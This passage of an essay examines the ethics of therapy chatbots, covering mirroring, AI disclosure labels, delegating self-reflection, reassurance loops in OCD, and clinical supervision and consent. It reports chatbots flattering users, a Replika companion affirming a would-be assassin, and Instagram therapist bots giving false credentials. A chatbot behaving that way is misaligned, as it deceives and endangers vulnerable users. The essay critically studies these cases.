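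The appeal to statistics is the weaker part. How a system produces its sentences doesn't show that the reasons in them are bad, and current models can defend a claim in detail or find the flaw in an objection. The point about commitment is harder to dismiss. If the man disputes the suggestion, a chatbot trained to please may abandon it at once and argue the opposite just as fluently, so he learns nothing from having objected. Better training could make the chatbot more consistent, but even if the company that runs it might have a reputation or relationship at risk, the chatbot itself would not.

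Having someone vouch for what is said matters most for interpretations and advice. It matters less for a breathing exercise, since the user can try it and see whether it helps. A user can still treat the chatbot's interpretations as guesses and take them to a friend or therapist who will stand by an opinion. The lack of attitudes that keeps a chatbot from vouching for what it says also helps make it easier to confide in.

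### Mirroring and change

In *Perceived Support Is Not Psychological Change*, Mahat-Shamir, Payes and Kagan (2026) suggest that people feel better after talking to a chatbot, even if nobody is listening or answering, mainly because of "structured mirroring", in which the chatbot restates the user's trouble in a fuller and tidier form. In their example, a user feels overwhelmed by their mother's decline. The chatbot replies that this sounds heavy and painful, suggests that the user feels both concern for their mother and fear about what her decline means for them, and asks which part is most difficult. An exchange like this can calm people and help them reflect without changing their original account of the problem.

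Mahat-Shamir and colleagues distinguish three results a satisfied user might report. Perceived support is the experience of feeling heard or understood, whatever the source. Symptom regulation is a short-term change in distress, anxiety or low mood. Psychological change is a lasting shift in how people experience themselves and others. They think that chatbots mostly provide perceived support and symptom regulation, and that lasting change usually requires an encounter with another mind.

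They borrow the reason from the literary theorist Mikhail Bakhtin, who wrote of a "surplus of seeing": another person can see things about me that I can't see from where I stand. They also cite the psychoanalyst Thomas Ogden's "analytic third", a psychological space that patient and therapist create between them, in which new emotional patterns become possible. Both ideas require two people with separate points of view.

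Their own example somewhat weakens the theory. The chatbot brought up a fear of what the decline might mean personally, which the user had not mentioned and might not have considered. ELIZA could do little more than rearrange a user's words, but a current language model can easily produce a thought the user has never had. Mahat-Shamir and colleagues could correctly reply that the thought comes from nobody in particular, but they would still need to show that only a thought from a particular person can change someone.

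Their paper is a viewpoint without new data. They accept that much human therapy aims only to relieve symptoms and that even deeper therapy often fails to transform anyone. They leave open whether chatbots can produce lasting change. To find out, researchers would have to follow users long enough to see whether their relationships and self-understanding change along with their symptom scores.

Turkle draws a similar line between feeling better and changing. She writes that therapists try to develop an "inner capacity for relationship, empathy, and resiliency", and don't necessarily try to send patients home happier or less lonely. Her example is an avatar that looks and talks like someone who has died. It might comfort a mourner, but she asks whether it would also let the mourner refuse to say goodbye.

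### Deception, and what a label changes

A chatbot can deceive users into thinking they are talking to a person, and a clear notice that it is an AI largely fixes that. But users who have read the notice can still feel cared for, even though the chatbot doesn't care about them. Turkle thinks notices are weak protection against this because everything else about the product, beginning with its use of the word "I", implies a person. She wants developers to stop making products that pretend to be people.

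Turkle's example is a chatbot that tells an anxious user "I'll always be on your side". Adults can compare that promise with the support of people who have gone with them to the doctor or filled their refrigerator after a death. Children have had less chance to learn the difference, and Turkle would keep such products away from them.

Alison Darcy, the founder of Woebot, argues in her statement for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences that the bond is a means to an end, because users who feel understood and respected are more willing to do the hard exercises that help them. She contrasts this with companion apps, which sell the relationship itself. But on the questionnaire developers commonly use to measure the bond, users report whether they feel the chatbot cares about them even when they do things it may not approve of. If Turkle is right, a user who agrees is either mistaken or not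 speaking literally, and a developer who tries to raise the score has a reason to encourage the mistake.

Still, many people know that they are talking to a machine and value it anyway. Participants in trials of therapy chatbots generally know this, so whatever relief those trials find does not depend on believing that a person is typing. Readers cry over characters they know to be invented, and nobody accuses the novelist of fraud. A novel, however, doesn't tell the reader that it is proud of her. Developers could remove lines of that kind and keep the exercises, which would answer much of the deception argument without satisfying Weizenbaum. (Whether users understand what duties a product owes them is a separate matter of consent.)

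In *Comparing the Value of Perceived Human Versus AI-Generated Empathy* (2025), Rubin, Li and colleagues report nine studies with 6,282 participants. Participants described their own emotional situations and received AI-written replies labelled as coming from either a human or an AI. They rated the replies labelled as human as more empathic and supportive, and felt better after reading them. The difference came mainly from replies that emphasised sharing the person's feelings and caring about them, which fits Turkle's view of what people want from a listener. Participants also gave lower ratings when they suspected that a supposed human had used AI.

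In *AI Can Help People Feel Heard, but an AI Label Diminishes This Impact*, Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) separated the effect of who wrote a message from the effect of who recipients were told wrote it. AI-written messages made recipients feel more heard than human-written ones did, but believing that a message came from AI made them feel less heard. A chatbot's reply may therefore be better than a person's but lose some of its benefit when the recipient is told it came from AI.

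Knowing that an AI wrote a reply doesn't always make people rate it lower. *Third-Party Evaluators Perceive AI as More Compassionate than Expert Humans* (Ovsyannikova, de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) reports four experiments in which 556 participants compared AI replies with replies by people, including trained crisis responders. The participants rated the AI replies as more compassionate, even when they knew which ones the AI had written. But they were judging replies to somebody else's troubles, and a reader may care less about who wrote a kind message when it is addressed to another person.

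These results give developers a reason to be honest about using AI. If people value a reply more because they think a human wrote it, a company that hides the AI's role gets part of the reply's effect from a false belief. The results don't establish that people are right to care about the author, since the lower ratings could come from prejudice or from low expectations of software. High ratings for AI wouldn't refute Weizenbaum either, because he was alarmed by how readily people took to talking to a machine. The ratings also cover only short written replies, and over months of therapy a patient might come to care much more, or much less, about whether the therapist is a person.

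## The case against handing over one's own reflection

Weizenbaum and Turkle worried about who, if anyone, is listening. Another objection is that even a chatbot that understood its users perfectly might harm them by doing the reflection they needed to do themselves.

This objection has three versions that are easy to confuse. The learning version is that users miss out on practice that would have made them better at reflecting. The authority version is that they come to trust a system's account of their lives over their own. The ownership version is that an insight accepted from outside is worth less than one a person reaches themselves, even when it is correct. Any of these can be true without the others. A user with nothing left to learn could still defer too readily to a chatbot. If the chatbot's interpretations were always right, most worries about misplaced trust would be resolved,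 but the ownership objection would remain.

### Practice and discomfort

Vinh, Goodman and Sherrill argue in *Psychiatry's Blind Spot* (2026) that patients in psychotherapy make progress by actively practising skills. They write that people who rely on a general-purpose chatbot may hand over the work of gathering information, analysing emotions, making meaning and committing to decisions. Therapy tries to strengthen the abilities this work requires, so a patient who hands it over misses the practice.

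Their commentary has only indirect evidence for this. It cites preliminary findings that people's brains are less engaged when they write with AI than when they write alone, and a study that links compulsive ChatGPT use to anxiety, burnout and poor sleep. But writing an essay isn't much like getting over a fear, and anxiety and poor sleep may lead people to use ChatGPT rather than result from it.

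Research on ordinary learning gives the argument more support. The philosopher John Danaher reviews some of it in *Towards an Ethics of AI Assistants* (2018). Since the 1970s, psychologists have found that people remember material better when they had to work for it. In one experiment, participants solved a puzzle about ferrying missionaries and cannibals across a river, some with on-screen prompts showing which moves the rules allowed. The prompts made people faster at first, but in the long run those without them solved the puzzle more efficiently and made fewer wrong moves. Eight months later, they also remembered the solution better.

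The man who hasn't driven since his crash could end up in a similar position, although working through a fear is different from solving a puzzle. If a chatbot points out every time that "I will lose control of the car" is only a prediction, he may not learn to recognize this himself.

Practice in therapy is also often unpleasant, which gives patients a reason to avoid it. In *AI Chatbots and the Erosion of Therapeutic Discomfort* (Psychiatric Times, 2026), a practising therapist argues that discomfort is often a critical part of healing, and that agreeable chatbots make clients less able to tolerate it. The article goes too far in claiming that chatbots can't challenge destructive patterns at all, since a user can ask for criticism and get it. But a person in distress is unlikely to ask. The therapist still lets clients use chatbots to organise their thoughts before a session or rehearse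 a difficult conversation, and objects mainly to using them for reassurance whenever discomfort arises.

The harm of reassurance is clearest in obsessive-compulsive disorder. A new mother with the disorder, horrified by an unwanted thought of harming her baby, might ask a chatbot whether it means she is dangerous. The chatbot replies that many new parents have such thoughts and that having one doesn't mean she wants to act on it. Her fear drops within seconds, and she learns that asking brings relief. But no answer can make her completely certain, so the doubt comes back. She may wonder whether she described the thought properly or whether the chatbot was just being kind, and she is now more likely to ask again. Because she keeps asking, she never finds out whether the fear would have faded without an answer, or whether she could have looked after the baby while feeling it.

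A better-informed chatbot wouldn't break this loop of repeated questions and answers, because every answer can already be accurate. A husband who keeps answering the same question also keeps the loop going, and therapists often ask families to stop answering. But a husband gets tired, goes to work and eventually wonders what is going on, whereas a chatbot will still answer the hundredth time.

In Prospect's *Why I should never have used ChatGPT as an OCD therapist* (2025), a writer with OCD describes asking ChatGPT for advice after a severe panic attack. Their therapist had retired and their life had begun to slide out of control. The chatbot's warm reply calmed them, and they kept returning over the next few weeks, once for an hour-long conversation about low mood. They knew that seeking reassurance online is an OCD compulsion, but told themselves that someone with their experience could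 use the chatbot safely. Then ChatGPT repeatedly advised a drastic life change that they didn't want, which sent them into a meltdown. They realised that they had begun to trust it as they would a trained professional and that it had enabled the rumination they needed to stop, so they logged out and emailed a new therapist.

One person's account can't show what would have happened without ChatGPT, and the writer was already getting worse. But it does show how a measurement could mislead, because the writer's rating of the chatbot after the first conversation would have counted as a success.

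The OCD case also complicates the idea that people should do their own reflecting, because this writer needed to reflect less. Patients with OCD practise leaving a question unanswered, and a chatbot could help by declining to answer the same question twice and suggesting that the user wait an hour. The learning version is therefore an objection to what chatbots usually do. A therapy chatbot could meet it by setting exercises and then holding back its help.

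### Whose account to believe

The philosopher Eleanor Byrne introduced the term "narrative deference" for relying on someone else's account of experiences that are central to one's own life story. Asking a sister which year the family went to Spain doesn't count. But a woman who has seizures may need her partner to tell her how she behaves before them, and may come to rely on the partner's view of what she was feeling too.

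Such deference can be reasonable. *Narrative deference* (Byrne, 2024) gives the examples of deferring to parents to keep a coherent story about oneself, to a doctor to make sense of an overwhelming situation, and to a partner to prevent conflict. But deference makes a person's most basic sense of self vulnerable to someone else. People don't need to trust the other party much to defer, only to trust the other party's account more than their own. Those who have lost confidence in their memory or judgement are therefore especially exposed, and they are also likely to be looking for help.

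In *Knowing oneself through and with AI*, Osler (2025) applies the idea to chatbots. A chatbot can't fill in missing childhood memories as a parent can, because it wasn't there, but it can still offer an interpretation. Osler thinks users may defer to that interpretation because the chatbot talks like another person, yet they also believe it has a machine's impartiality and knows more about the world than they do. Chatbots have absorbed prejudices about race, gender and nationality from their training data. A user from a minority might therefore come away with a story that fits the majority's expectations, and question it less than if a relative had told it. Osler's analysis is philosophical and doesn't establish how often users defer in this way.

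The Jungian analyst Philippe Jacquet, in *ChatGPT Therapy and the Work You Cannot Delegate* (2026), suggests why the deference might last. Patients who idealise their analyst eventually catch the analyst in a mistake, and can then rely somewhat more on their own judgement again. When a chatbot gets something wrong, users tend to blame the prompt or the model and look for a better one. Jacquet admits a professional interest, and the claim rests on clinical impressions, but it would explain why people who constantly complain about a chatbot's errors still consult it about their marriages.

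Osler also worries about the opposite problem, that chatbots give users too much control over their own stories. A user can get a chatbot to seem to confirm almost anything by choosing what to disclose and rewording the question. Osler's sister would agree that Osler is bossy but would doubt that she is quiet, whereas a sycophantic chatbot might well accept both claims. In an extreme case, Jaswant Singh Chail, who was later diagnosed with psychosis, believed he was a trained assassin, and his Replika companion reassured him of his abilities. Police arrested him at Windsor Castle in 2021 after he set out to kill Queen Elizabeth II.

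A user can control a chatbot and defer to it at the same time. Jacquet gives an invented example, based on a pattern seen in clinical work, of someone who spends months describing a partner's behaviour to a chatbot and is told each time that the partner is a narcissist. The user supplies all the evidence but treats the conclusion as an outside opinion. From then on, the user interprets everything to fit the diagnosis, taking cruelty as narcissism, kindness as manipulation, and a friend's doubts as a failure to understand. Jacquet grants that the diagnosis may be right, but the user no longer has any way to find out if it is wrong.

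When clients bring a chatbot's interpretation to a session, Jacquet doesn't argue with it, since that would only make them choose between two experts. Instead, Jacquet asks what else the dream or quarrel could mean. With two or three possible readings, the client has to start thinking again. This seems a good answer to the authority version of the argument, and users can do it without a therapist by asking a friend for another reading or having the chatbot argue for one. It won't help someone who accepts whichever reading comes last.

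### Being told and seeing for oneself

Even if the chatbot is right and the user has good reason to trust it, something could still be missing from the user's self-knowledge. Moran (2001) explains this most clearly in *Authority and Estrangement*. He describes a patient in psychoanalysis who becomes convinced that she is angry with a dead parent for abandoning her. The analyst's explanation is persuasive, and she can see the evidence in her own behaviour. Yet when she considers whether her parent did abandon or betray her, she finds that the answer is no, or that she can't say, so she knows about her anger much as she might know about a stranger's.

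In *Replies to Critics* (2007), Moran calls the two ways of knowing one's own mind "attribution" and "avowal". The patient attributes anger to herself on the basis of evidence. Ordinarily, a person would answer "Am I angry with her?" by asking "Did she wrong me?" If she decides the answer is yes, she can avow her anger. She can give reasons for it, and would expect to give it up if she learned that the wrong never happened. The patient's anger isn't connected to her reasons in this way, so she could be quite sure that nobody had abandoned her and still be angry.

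Greater accuracy wouldn't fix this. A 2004 review of Moran's *Authority and Estrangement* describes someone who can make extremely reliable psychoanalytic diagnoses of herself without conscious thought. She would report her feelings correctly but might still not endorse them. She would be in the same position if a chatbot made the diagnoses. *Moran on self-knowledge and practical agency* notes that Moran considers the inability to avow one's own state of mind an ethically damaging defect. For example, a woman who has learned that she is angry with her sister but can't see what her sister did wrong doesn't know what there is to forgive.

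Philosophers have objected that Moran makes feelings too intellectual, as though people became angry only after judging that anger was justified. Moran denies that his view of deliberation is "intellectualist" in any objectionable sense. The objection seems to have some force in therapy, where people often learn what they feel from a clenched jaw or a partner's remark and may understand the reason weeks later, so being told what they feel can help them begin to understand it. Moran's distinction therefore gives users a reason not to stop at a chatbot's interpretation, but it doesn't show that they should never ask for one.

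People may well stop reflecting once a chatbot has given them an explanation. Osler draws on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, who argues that the pleasant feeling of understanding something encourages people to stop inquiring, whether or not they have understood it. Jacquet sees this in clients who arrive with a dream and a chatbot's explanation of it. The explanation is usually reasonable, but when the analyst asks what the dream was like, there is sometimes a long pause because the client had stopped examining the dream.

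Kant had a harsher explanation for why people let others think for them. In *What Is Enlightenment?*, published in 1784, he blames laziness and cowardice. His examples are a book that thinks for its reader, "a pastor who acts as my conscience" and a physician who prescribes a diet. "I have no need to think, if only I can pay," he writes, imagining such a person. (Many chatbots are free.)

Kant's examples aren't equally good. *Kant on Enlightenment*, a chapter for the Oxford Handbook of Kant, points out that relying on a dietician is perfectly sensible, but finds some merit in the idea that nobody should hand over their conscience. People who do so end up with a belief about what is right without appreciating the reasons for it. The chapter also distinguishes between two of Kant's images, the baby walker and leading strings. A toddler in a baby walker isn't really walking, because the frame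 holds the child up. A toddler on leading strings does walk, but an adult behind decides where. A chatbot can likewise replace its users' thinking or steer it.

It is unfair to accuse someone who is ill or exhausted of laziness or cowardice, and Kant was criticising people who could think for themselves but chose not to. He also made thinking for oneself sound rather solitary. Rini (2023), in *A Talking Cure for Autonomy Traps*, defends a more sociable Kantianism, in which people learn to govern themselves by exchanging reasons with others and accepting limits on what they may do. On this view, talking over a quarrel with somebody is part of thinking for oneself. Rini objects that chatbots resemble people but do as they are told, and that someone who gets used to this may lose some self-control.

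### A quarrel with a sister

How much these arguments matter depends on what the user asks for. Suppose a woman's sister tells her, in front of their mother, that she "never turns up" when there is work to do. The woman is furious, and that evening she opens a chatbot.

She begins by asking the chatbot for questions to think about. It suggests considering which words hurt the most, whether any of it was true, and what she wishes her sister understood. She has delegated the choice of what to examine, but she still has to find the answers, so the reflection is clearly her own.

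The learning version may even favour the chatbot at this level. Danaher describes the scientist David Krakauer's comparison of an abacus with a calculator. Skilled abacus users can do without the device because they have learned to picture it, while relying on a calculator doesn't make people better at sums without one. Good questions could work like an abacus if she remembers to ask them herself after the next quarrel. They still pose a slight problem of authority, since a question like "How long has she treated you this way?" assumes a pattern that may not exist. Such a question steers her as leading-strings would, and this is easy to miss because the chatbot hasn't stated an opinion.

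Then she asks what the quarrel was really about, and the chatbot suggests that the remark hurt because she already feels guilty about living two hundred miles from their mother. The chatbot has now interpreted the quarrel for her. The authority version applies strongly here, because the chatbot has heard only one side and has never met the sister, yet sounds well informed.

Whether she owns the insight depends on what she does with it. She might think of the visits she cancelled and recognise the guilt at once. She might reject the idea and realise that she is jealous of how close her mother and sister have become, in which case a wrong interpretation has helped her. Or she might accept it because it sounds right and start telling friends about her "guilt issues". She would then resemble Moran's patient. She misses very little practice at reflecting if she borrows one interpretation, but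 she could miss a lot if she borrows one after every quarrel.

Finally, she asks the chatbot to say who was in the wrong and to write an apology she can send. It replies that both sisters were partly at fault and writes four graceful sentences, including "I've thought a lot about what you said," which she sends. She has now delegated the judgement, the decision about what to do and the wording, so all three versions of the argument apply. She has had no practice at weighing her own conduct, has accepted a verdict based on half the evidence, and has apologised for something she may not believe was wrong. She has not yet worked out which visits she is sorry about, though her sister may ask.

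Delegating reflection can also matter to the person who receives the message. Danaher discusses an argument by the philosopher Evan Selinger about apps that automatically send affectionate messages to a partner. Selinger argues that some messages are valuable because the sender is thinking of the other person at that moment, and that automation removes that attention. Danaher considers this about as close as anyone will get to an objection in principle, but he limits its scope. A text saying that someone has arrived safely is useful whoever or whatever sends it, and messages arranged in advance can still be sincere.

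The same is true of apologies. A woman who has spent a week thinking and knows what she is sorry for, but can't find the words, could honestly send a chatbot's draft after removing anything false. Someone who also asks the chatbot whether she owes an apology can easily skip working out whether she is sorry. Researchers have begun to measure how often people delegate this much, and to design chatbots that prompt users to think first.

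### Help people already use

People have never reflected entirely alone. Friends interpret each other's quarrels and draft each other's messages, and long before there were therapists, priests told people what they had done wrong and what to do about it. Danaher argues that nobody's preferences and beliefs are entirely of their own making, and that churches once had far more power over ordinary people's choices than today's technology companies may have. Diaries also help people reflect, and Osler notes that telling a chatbot about a bad day resembles writing in one, since the user has to select details and make sense of them while typing.

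A diary doesn't answer back, and a good friend may know the other person in a quarrel and think she had a point. But friends also take sides, and plenty of therapists have been too fond of their own theories. Jacquet says that a finished account of a patient would be no more useful from an analyst than from a machine. If that is right, the argument that people need to own their insights applies as much to a therapist who hands them out as to AI. The difference is that a friend can offer a few opinions before wanting to talk about something else, while a chatbot can offer one on every disagreement a person has and will often revise it on request.

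Some people also can't begin without help. A severely depressed man may be unable to believe that he has ever felt better. Osler reports the philosopher Anna Bortolan's suggestion that digital records can support a person's sense of who they are at such times, for example when a mood tracker shows that earlier episodes passed within weeks. A record of many bad years could instead make it harder for him to see himself as happy. Danaher cites research suggesting that people who are short of money or time have less attention left for other problems, and argues that AI assistance could relieve some of that burden. A woman with two jobs and a sick mother may have to choose between a chatbot's interpretation and no reflection at all. Even the learning version allows such help, as long as it decreases once she can manage without it.

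Much reflection is also worthless. People who ruminate go over the same injury without reaching anything new, and psychologists associate rumination with depression. If the woman has spent three weeks composing speeches to her sister, a quick verdict and a decent draft might be a kindness to everyone. Danaher quotes the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead, who compared thinking to cavalry charges, which are limited in number and best kept for decisive moments. A quarrel with a sister may be one of those moments, but rehearsing it over and over is not. A chatbot that always asks another question can also prolong rumination, as Prospect's writer found, and people who are ruminating are badly placed to judge whether the chatbot is helping them stop or keeping them going.

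### Result or doing

Danaher suggests deciding what to delegate by asking whether a task's value lies in its result or in doing it. People split a restaurant bill to get the right figure, so they lose nothing by using a machine. He would generally avoid AI help when a task is valuable in itself, the loss of ability is likely to be widespread, and the practical benefit is slight. He was writing in 2018 about phone assistants and messaging apps and didn't apply the test to therapy, but it shows fairly well where people still disagree.

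The learning version is about results. The mother with OCD wants to be able to live with doubt, and practice is valuable because it helps her do that. If a pill did the same thing safely, the learning version would give her no reason to refuse it. Colby's side can accept this and ask for trials that test patients some time after they stop using the chatbot.

The authority version is mostly about results too. Deferring to an assistant is dangerous when its account is wrong or serves someone else's interests. A good record of accuracy would reduce that danger but not remove it, because a company can change or withdraw its product. Danaher advises people to keep up their own abilities when they have a high risk of losing access to the assistant. That risk is easy to underestimate here, since even someone who always carries a phone can't consult it during an argument without the other person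 noticing.

Only the ownership version depends on the value of doing the reflection oneself. Some tasks can't be done by anyone else. Nobody can forgive the woman's sister on her behalf, for example. If a chatbot tells her that forgiveness would be best, she has learned something, but she hasn't forgiven anyone. The same seems true of being sorry and of coming to terms with a death. A pragmatist can admit this and reply that such tasks are few, and that most of what people bring to chatbots is not among them. Those who care about ownership think there are many, because people form their characters through many small judgements, such as whether they were unkind at dinner.

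Danaher lets individual judgment and social norms determine which activities are valuable in themselves. This makes it harder to argue that people *ought* to do their own reflecting. A man who finds self-examination tedious and treats his family better because of a chatbot's good advice may be missing something, but it is hard to say that he wrongs anyone. The woman's sister has a better complaint, because she was told that somebody had thought a lot about what she said.

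## The case for limited use under clinical supervision

Those who favour limited use would let AI do some of the work of therapy once somebody has specified what it is for, which patients may use it and who oversees it. They want chatbots to be treated much as doctors treat a drug, which they prescribe for a particular condition, at a particular dose, and then check how the patient responds.

Many therapists seem to hold a version of this view. *Generative artificial intelligence in psychotherapy* analyses survey comments from 354 clinicians in 25 countries. They thought AI couldn't replace the therapeutic relationship and seemed to reject it for therapy itself, but conditionally accepted it for writing notes, teaching patients about their conditions and thinking through cases. However, the analysis covers only clinicians who chose to comment, and therapists have an obvious interest in concluding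 that they are irreplaceable.

*A Critical Discussion of Strategies and Ramifications of Implementing Conversational Agents* (Herbener, Klincewicz and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to fit a chatbot into treatment. In stepped care, patients start with the least intensive treatment that might work and move up if it fails. A man with mild depression might do a chatbot's exercises for six weeks and see a psychologist if he is no better. In blended care, he and his therapist would decide together what to do in person and what to leave to software. For example, the chatbot might track his symptoms between sessions.

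Stepped care saves more of the therapist's time, but it works only if somebody notices when the first step has failed. In the usage data, a patient who stops opening the app because he feels hopeless looks much like one who stops because he has recovered. Herbener and colleagues were mostly describing a plan, since they knew of no service that had systematically built chatbots into stepped care for any condition.

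### Which patients to exclude

Tekin and Delehanty's *Beyond Doomsday Fears* (2026) offers a framework for assessing the harms of AI psychotherapy. In Ranisch and Meier's summary, Tekin and Delehanty start from the same shortage of therapists that motivated Colby. They warn that users may become dependent on tools that are always available, and that chatbots may treat patients less well because they can't reflect on themselves. Both warnings concern results, and Ranisch and Meier think that Tekin and Delehanty, unlike Weizenbaum, would accept a chatbot that could form a therapeutic alliance.

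These harms can vary between patients, so the framework could allow a chatbot for some people and refuse it for others. Several published replies to the article discuss that choice. The title of one, *Indication Is Key to Prevent Inverse Care*, combines two medical ideas. An indication is a condition that a treatment is appropriate for. The inverse care law, proposed by the British doctor Julian Tudor Hart in 1971, holds that good care tends to be scarcest where people need it most. Offering a chatbot to everyone could make this worse if people with mild problems benefit while people with severe illness get a cheap product that doesn't suit them.

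Another reply discusses Tessa, an eating-disorder chatbot that the US National Eating Disorders Association offered to the public. The association withdrew it in 2023 after reports that it had recommended cutting calories and losing weight. Researchers had written Tessa's original responses in advance, but the company that ran it had since added generative AI, apparently without the association's approval. Specifying a tool's purpose and patients is therefore not enough if the tool can change afterwards.

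Eating disorders are a hard case because advice harmless to most people can be dangerous to these patients. A request for a filling lunch under 300 calories looks harmless if nothing shows that the person asking is starving. Winecoff and Klyman (2025), in *From Symptoms to Systems*, interviewed 15 clinicians, researchers and advocates and sorted the risks they described into seven categories. They argue that existing safeguards tend to overlook subtle but clinically important cues. Patients can't be expected to catch the errors themselves. Psychiatric Times (2025) describes a study in which 26 patients used an eating-disorder chatbot for ten days. Many of its replies were inappropriate or wrong, and no patient questioned any of the mistakes.

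*The Problem of Atypicality* (2025) extends the argument to psychiatric patients in general. Language models learn from patterns across a whole population, so their replies suit typical readers, but a psychiatric patient may interpret the same words differently. For example, "Trust your instincts" is ordinary encouragement for a nervous job applicant, but a man who believes his neighbours are poisoning him could take it as a reason to act. The paper argues that better instructions and extra training can't fully solve this, and proposes approving chatbots in stages, for particular settings, with approval that can be withdrawn.

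Somebody also has to recognise the patients who should be excluded. *Responsible and innovative AI for mental health care*, from a study group of the American College of Neuropsychopharmacology, cites a test of psychiatric diagnosis in which GPT-4 missed about a quarter of cases (a sensitivity of 76%) and about three in five of the diagnoses it made were wrong (a positive predictive value of 39%). GPT-4 dates from 2023 and newer models may do much better, but any chatbot that screens its own users depends on what they choose to type.

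Blanket exclusions also have drawbacks. A woman with bipolar disorder may want help keeping a sleep diary, which is quite different from therapy, but a ban based on her diagnosis would deny her both. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, a case report, suggests that clinicians could explore with a patient a plan to restrict chatbot access during acute psychosis, where the risk warrants it. This seems better than a permanent ban, especially if they draw up the plan while the patient is well.

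### Allen Frances and the line between mild and severe

The psychiatrist Allen Frances chaired the task force behind DSM-IV, the fourth edition of American psychiatry's diagnostic manual. He is more impressed by chatbots than most of their critics are. In *Warning* (Frances, 2025), he describes reviewing several recent chatbot therapy sessions and finding them all good and some brilliant. He thinks chatbots are useful for the majority of users, who have everyday problems or milder disorders, but dangerous for a minority with more severe problems, such as psychosis, bipolar disorder, suicidal impulses or eating disorders. He also includes conspiracy theories and political extremism in this list.

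Chatbots' tendency to validate users explains both halves of this judgement. It comforts a shy man who thinks he embarrassed himself at a party, but also encourages a manic man who plans to spend his savings. Frances added a commercial reason. Developers have mostly trained chatbots for mild anxiety and depression, because these are the most common complaints and offer the most training material and the largest market. He expected healthier patients to gradually move to chatbots, and urged therapists to retrain for severe illness, emergencies, and work with children, families and groups. He acknowledged that his opinions rested mostly on "intuition and experience, not facts".

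By December 2026 his emphasis had changed. In *Dr. Allen Frances on Mental Health Chatbots and the Future of Therapy*, Webb (2026) interviews him about patients who already consult chatbots between sessions, often without telling their therapists. Frances wants therapists to bring the chatbot into the treatment as an assistant. Therapist and patient would write instructions for what it should and shouldn't do with that patient, which he says takes little time and no technical skill. A patient with health anxiety might tell it to stop discussing whether a headache could be a tumour and to suggest an exercise she has practised instead.

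The patient can easily get around such instructions by deleting them or opening a different chatbot. But she helped write them and knows what they are for, which can't be said of a standard warning.

Frances has also changed the list of people who shouldn't use a chatbot therapist at all until the products are much safer. It now covers everyone with severe mental illness, chronic social isolation, addictive tendencies or dementia, as well as religious and political extremists. Isolation is the most awkward entry because isolated people often have the fewest alternatives and may have nobody to tell them to stop. Extremists are unlikely to exclude themselves, and Frances had conceded in 2025 that warnings wouldn't stop "the wrong people from using" chatbots.

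Severity also changes. Someone who was mildly depressed in March can be suicidal by June, so eligibility decided at sign-up needs to be checked again later. Those checks would be a large part of a supervising clinician's job.

### A counsellor, a practice client or an assistant

The risks depend on the AI's role. *AI Systems in Text-Based Online Counselling* (Steigerwald, Burghardt and colleagues, 2026) compares a bot that counsels people on its own, a simulator that plays a client so that trainees can practise, and a tool that helps a human counsellor by summarising messages, flagging risks or drafting replies. It applies the same four principles to each.

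| Principle | Autonomous bot | Training simulator | Counsellor's assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Must protect confidences yet detect a crisis in them | Must not reveal the real people behind its cases, or trainees' results | Processes clients' words, perhaps without their knowledge |
| Fairness | May misread distress that people express in unfamiliar ways | May teach a whole cohort the same stereotypes | May bias the counsellor's replies without either person noticing |
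| Autonomy | Must say it is AI and pass users to a human on request | Trainees must know the client is artificial | Clients need a choice about AI, and counsellors must feel free to overrule it |
| Accountability | No human makes the decisions in the conversation | Practice must carry over to real clients | The counsellor answers for advice that AI may have shaped |

Steigerwald and colleagues consider the autonomous bot the riskiest of the three. The simulator poses the least direct risk because no patient is present when a trainee says the wrong thing. Colby's group also worked on a simulator, a 1972 program called PARRY that imitated a paranoid patient. In a laboratory study of a modern successor, Patient-Ψ, practice with simulated patients improved accuracy in understanding a case by 18%. Steigerwald and colleagues caution that studies often measure how well the simulator performs, not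 how trainees later do with real clients, who are less predictable.

AI tools that assist human supporters have also had some good results. In a randomised trial with 300 volunteers from the peer-support platform TalkLife, a tool called HAILEY suggested changes to their messages and raised the empathy of the conversations by 19.6%. A human still decides what to send, but this is a weak safeguard if a counsellor approves a draft every thirty seconds. People under time pressure tend to accept what software suggests, and counsellors who rely on drafts may gradually lose the skill to judge them. The client also may not know that AI is involved.

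### What people need to know before they consent

In January 2023 Rob Morris, a co-founder of the online peer-support service Koko, announced on Twitter that it had used GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, to help support about 4,000 people. Volunteers could edit the model's draft replies or send them unchanged. According to Morris, recipients rated these messages higher than those written by humans alone, and response times fell by half. But he said the messages stopped working once people learned that a machine had helped write them, and Koko withdrew the feature.

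Critics accused Koko of experimenting on distressed people without their informed consent. Morris replied that nobody had chatted with GPT-3 unknowingly, that he had worded his first post badly, and that the trial was exempt from the usual consent requirements. Whoever was right, Koko already had a human who could check each message, which is what advocates of supervision usually ask for. That check can protect people from a bad reply, but it doesn't tell them whether a person or an AI wrote it.

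To consent properly, people need to know that they are dealing with a machine, or that one helped write what they read. They can't always find out by asking. 404 Media's *Instagram's AI Chatbots Lie About Being Licensed Therapists* describes how user-made therapist characters on Instagram gave false licence numbers, practices and education when a reporter pressed them for their credentials.

They also need to know what the system can and can't do. In 1982, the psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum and colleagues introduced the term "therapeutic misconception" to describe research volunteers' assumption that a trial's procedures were designed for their personal benefit. A chatbot user can make a similar mistake even when she knows the chatbot is software. She may assume that somebody has checked that its method suits her, that it must keep her secrets, or that it will send help if she mentions an overdose.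 Steigerwald and colleagues point out that autonomous systems can't call the emergency services.

Herbener and colleagues attribute the mistake to misplaced trust. Patients usually trust a clinic without calculating the odds each time, because professional duties and an institution back its advice. A chatbot can at most be reliable, and users have to judge that for themselves. If this is right, a user who trusts a chatbot as she would a therapist is mistaken even when its advice is good.

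Clinical supervision could make the misconception worse, since a clinic that recommends an app lends it the clinic's reputation. A patient who types about suicide at two in the morning may believe that her therapist will see the message, or she may assume that nobody will. In *Growing Ethical Concerns Surround AI Therapy Chatbots* (Kusterbeck, 2025), the physician and ethicist Matthew DeCamp says that some patients don't want their chatbot conversations shared with their care team, although the team would like to see them. A clinic therefore has to tell patients exactly who reads the conversations and how soon.

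A notice at sign-up is a poor way to explain all this to someone in crisis. *The Agony of Opacity* (2025) argues that people in severe distress need a higher standard of explanation than other users, and suggests prompting them to reflect on what a reply means before treating it as an instruction. Steigerwald and colleagues want people to be able to withdraw consent and to get human-only help without being penalized for refusing AI. The second condition is hard to meet where human help has a six-month waiting list.

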